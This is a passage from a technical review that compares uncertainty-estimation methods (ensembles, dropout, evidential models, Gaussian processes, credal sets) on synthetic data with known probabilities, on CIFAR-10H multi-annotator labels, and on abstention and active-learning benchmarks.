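The testbed results partly agree with the ImageNet out-of-distribution (OOD) results. In both, dropout and mean-field inference had no clear advantage over a single network. Deep ensembles beat a single network at detecting foreign images, and their error bands widen convincingly in toy plots, but they gained almost nothing on joint prediction in the testbed. One possible reason is that detection only requires ensemble members to disagree more on foreign inputs than on familiar ones, whereas a joint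 score depends on how much they disagree and which labels that disagreement links. We can't be sure, because the networks and data also differ.

### Six classifiers with known class probabilities

The testbed doesn't cover inputs far from the training data, because all its inputs come from one Gaussian. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, did look there. They scattered points of two classes around the origin of a plane, with the distance from the origin following a different gamma distribution in each class. In one of their data sets, the parameters imply that the odds of the inner class at distance r are

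8 · exp(−r/4)

Its probability is therefore about 0.89 near the centre, 0.5 at distance 8.3 and 0.05 at distance 20.

They trained six algorithms on 250 to 10,000 points. Four used neural networks: an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss meant to shrink uncertainty as data accumulate, an evidential model and Monte Carlo dropout. The other two were a Gaussian process (GP) classifier and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models where the points of each class lie. The uncertainty estimate was the standard deviation of the predicted class probability.

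All six methods were fairly well calibrated where training points were plentiful. With more data, the average uncertainty on test points fell or stayed level for five of them but rose for the evidential model. At distances of 80 and more, the neural networks mostly gave one class a probability near 1, with an uncertainty near zero, as Ulmer and Cinà's theorem about ReLU classifiers would lead us to expect. The GP's probabilities stayed near 0.5, with high uncertainty. The mixture was also uncertain, but its probabilities drifted towards 1 as the training set grew, possibly because of numerical errors.

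Grefsrud and colleagues count the networks' low uncertainty as a failure, but the known probabilities make this less clear. By the formula above, the outer class has a probability of 0.99999998 at distance 80, so a network that continued the trend would be almost certain, and right to be. On this data set's outer test points, the networks' probabilities did almost match the true ones. But a learner with no data there could not have known the true probabilities, and how unsure it should have been depends on a prior, which this generator, unlike the testbed, doesn't supply.

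A further experiment removed the trend by giving both classes the same distribution, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the two ensembles and dropout gave probabilities that varied greatly with the training settings and with direction. Under some settings the evidential model correctly gave 0.5, but its uncertainty was again close to zero. The GP's fitted prior variance shrank towards zero as data accumulated, so it predicted 0.5 with almost no uncertainty everywhere. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their three data sets.

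These results also agree only partly with the image benchmarks. The evidential model does poorly in both. Ensembles are among the better methods for detecting out-of-distribution images but gave almost no warning here, perhaps because pixel values have a limited range and these inputs do not.

### Using known noise to test the scores

Synthetic data can also expose faults in the scores that researchers use to compare methods. In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) generated data where the noise at input x had a standard deviation of x. They gave each prediction a random uncertainty, applied a standard recalibration, and ran the usual calibration check for regression intervals. The intervals passed, even though their widths were unrelated to the noise. Levi and colleagues propose grouping predictions by their stated uncertainty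 and comparing that uncertainty with the actual error in each group. If the uncertainties are random, the errors are about the same in every group.

Another approach is to score the true distribution alongside the models. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, using a curve with two branches where each outcome was equally likely to lie near either one. Their results show that a model can rank its errors well even when its predictive distribution is badly wrong. A deep ensemble with Gaussian outputs predicted the midpoint between the branches. It scored 0.007 on a test of ranking errors, where 0 is ideal, because an outcome's distance from the midpoint is easy to predict. But its negative log-likelihood was 0.81, far worse than the true distribution's −0.79.

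### Many labels for one photo

Nobody can write down the process that generates photos and their labels, but researchers can estimate the label distribution for a photo by asking many people to label it. CIFAR-10H contains 511,400 labels that 2,571 online workers gave to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. If 36 of 51 people choose "cat", the estimated probability of "cat" is 0.71. Data that pair each input with a distribution over labels are called first-order data.

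The votes are a sample, so the vote shares vary by chance. If the true probability of a class is 0.7, its share among 51 voters has a standard deviation of 0.064. A class with a true probability of 2% gets no votes 36% of the time. Using the votes also assumes that the workers' judgements follow the same distribution as the labels the network learned from.

Within these limits, we can use first-order data to measure how far the prediction for an individual image is from the votes. For a method that outputs a credal set of plausible distributions, we can check whether the set contains the voted distribution. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues ran this check on three smaller collections: microscope images of mouse bone, MRI scans graded for quality and computer-generated shapes. The table gives the share of images whose voted distribution lay within the method's probability ranges,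 followed by the average width of those ranges.

| Method | Mouse bone | MRI quality | Generated shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal ensembling | 0.036 / 0.12 | 0.267 / 0.13 | 0.305 / 0.12 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.045 / 0.16 | 0.833 / 0.67 | 0.084 / 0.09 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.029 / 0.14 | 0.233 / 0.13 | 0.296 / 0.12 |

On mouse bone, the ranges contained the votes for fewer than 5% of images. Credal relative likelihood reached 83% on the MRI scans, but its ranges were so wide that they excluded little, and the test set had only about 60 scans. Higher coverage also required larger sets on CIFAR-10H.

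Noise in the votes explains part of the low coverage. The test allows an error of only 0.005, but with 15 voters, the average for mouse bone, the share who choose a given class can have a standard deviation of 0.13. A set that contains the true distribution can therefore count as a miss. But the average total variation between predictions and votes on mouse bone was at least 0.22, while sampling 15 votes over three classes would produce at most about 0.15. The predictions were therefore wrong by more than the noise in the votes, and the sets were too narrow to reflect that error.

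Repeated labels can also show low coverage on individual images that an average hides. Hofman and colleagues tested four conformal methods, which output sets of labels adjusted to include the observed label 90% of the time. On mouse bone, all four achieved this on average. But the sets contained at least 90% of the votes for only 74% to 79% of the images, so coverage was below 90% for many images and above it for others.

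More voters would give a better estimate of the label distribution, and so of aleatoric uncertainty. They would also make it possible to measure a prediction's error more precisely, but not how much error a learner with that training data should have expected. A predicted set that contains every possible distribution always includes the voters' label distribution, and no number of votes determines how much narrower the set should be.

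The ranking doesn't match the OOD results. Credal relative likelihood was the best of the 23 methods at detecting near-OOD images on ImageNet. Among the three methods compared on first-order data, its average prediction was the farthest from the votes in all three collections, and its coverage was the highest in two and the lowest in the third. Three methods provide limited evidence, but the result fits the weak correlation of 0.21 that Mucsányi and colleagues found between how well methods detect OOD inputs and how well they match human disagreement.

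### Withholding doubtful predictions

Testing uncertainty estimates by abstention, or withholding doubtful predictions, needs only one label per input. Hofman and colleagues average the accuracy on the retained inputs over all possible shares of withheld predictions. The test assumes that the inputs resemble those met in use and that all errors are equally serious. Pignet and colleagues give the test some theoretical support by proving that no score retains more inputs at every error rate than one that ranks them by their true probability of error.

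On ImageNet, a deep ensemble scored highest, with 0.935, and a single network scored 0.927. Only six of the 23 methods beat the single network. Laplace and temperature scaling had both beaten it at OOD detection but scored lower than it here, with 0.916 and 0.914. Mean-field inference beat the single network here, with 0.930, but had a lower AUROC than it on both near and far foreign images.

Overall, the rankings of methods by abstention and by OOD detection agree fairly well. In Hofman and colleagues' published averages, the rank correlation between abstention and OOD detection is about 0.76 for far-OOD and 0.61 for near-OOD. Mucsányi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.27, but they used mildly corrupted photos as the OOD images and compared a different set of methods. Part of the agreement in the *probly* results comes from methods such as the posterior network, which did badly at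 everything.

A method can still do well at abstention and fail at detecting foreign images. SubEnsemble, which attaches ten output layers to one shared network, scored 0.994 for abstention on CIFAR-10, slightly above the single network's 0.993. Its AUROC for detecting foreign images was 0.50, no better than chance. The abstention test used total uncertainty, which a good single network already estimates well. Detection used epistemic uncertainty, and SubEnsemble's output layers rarely give different predictions.

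Abstention results depend less on the uncertainty formula than OOD detection results do. When Hofman and colleagues replaced entropy with squared differences for the deep ensemble on ImageNet, its average error rate on the retained images fell only from 6.55% to 6.49%, but its AUROC on NINCO, one of the near-OOD sets, fell from 0.849 to 0.787.

### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning looks like a natural test of epistemic uncertainty because it collects labels for the inputs on which the model is most uncertain. The model is retrained from scratch after each batch of labels, and the score is its average accuracy over all rounds.

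Hofman and colleagues compared uncertainty methods with a single network that used margin sampling, which picks the inputs whose two most probable classes are closest in probability. If the class probabilities are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the margin is 0.05. The table covers CIFAR-10 and two tabular data sets, one that describes capital letters by numerical features and one that is fully synthetic.

| Method and choice of examples | Letters | Synthetic | CIFAR-10 |
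|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, random | 0.934 | 0.875 | 0.794 |
| Single network, margin | 0.959 | 0.890 | 0.815 |
| Dropout, total uncertainty | 0.963 | 0.822 | 0.817 |
| Dropout, epistemic uncertainty | 0.962 | 0.655 | 0.817 |
| Deep ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble, epistemic uncertainty | 0.960 | 0.783 | 0.843 |
| Credal wrapper, total uncertainty | 0.960 | 0.858 | 0.835 |
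| Credal wrapper, epistemic uncertainty | 0.956 | 0.837 | 0.837 |

Hofman and colleagues write that no method beat a single network with margin sampling on tabular data. On the synthetic data, only the same network trained on slightly softened labels, also with margin sampling, beat it, scoring 0.893. Every method that chose examples by its own uncertainty score did worse there than a single network with randomly chosen examples. On the letters, dropout and a few other methods did slightly better than the single network with margin sampling, so the claim is slightly too strong.

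Total uncertainty generally did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty, and much better on the synthetic data. Hofman and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are useful. They add that the problem may be the estimates of epistemic uncertainty rather than the idea of using it.

The test also measures the choice of examples and the quality of the classifier together. On CIFAR-10, the ensembles clearly beat the single network, but ensembles trained on randomly chosen examples already matched the single network with margin sampling, so most of their advantage came from better predictions. The test further assumes that the most uncertain examples make a good batch, but 1,000 examples chosen together may include many similar ones.

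Across the single network and 20 methods on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between active learning performance and near-OOD detection is only about 0.4. Active learning used epistemic scores for the methods that had them. Deep ensembles and the credal wrapper did well on both tasks. Credal relative likelihood had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.917, among the highest, but scored 0.813 in active learning, slightly below the single network with margin sampling. A network with a Bayesian last layer had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.812, well below the single network's 0.872, but scored 0.824 in active learning, one of the two best results among methods that trained just one network.
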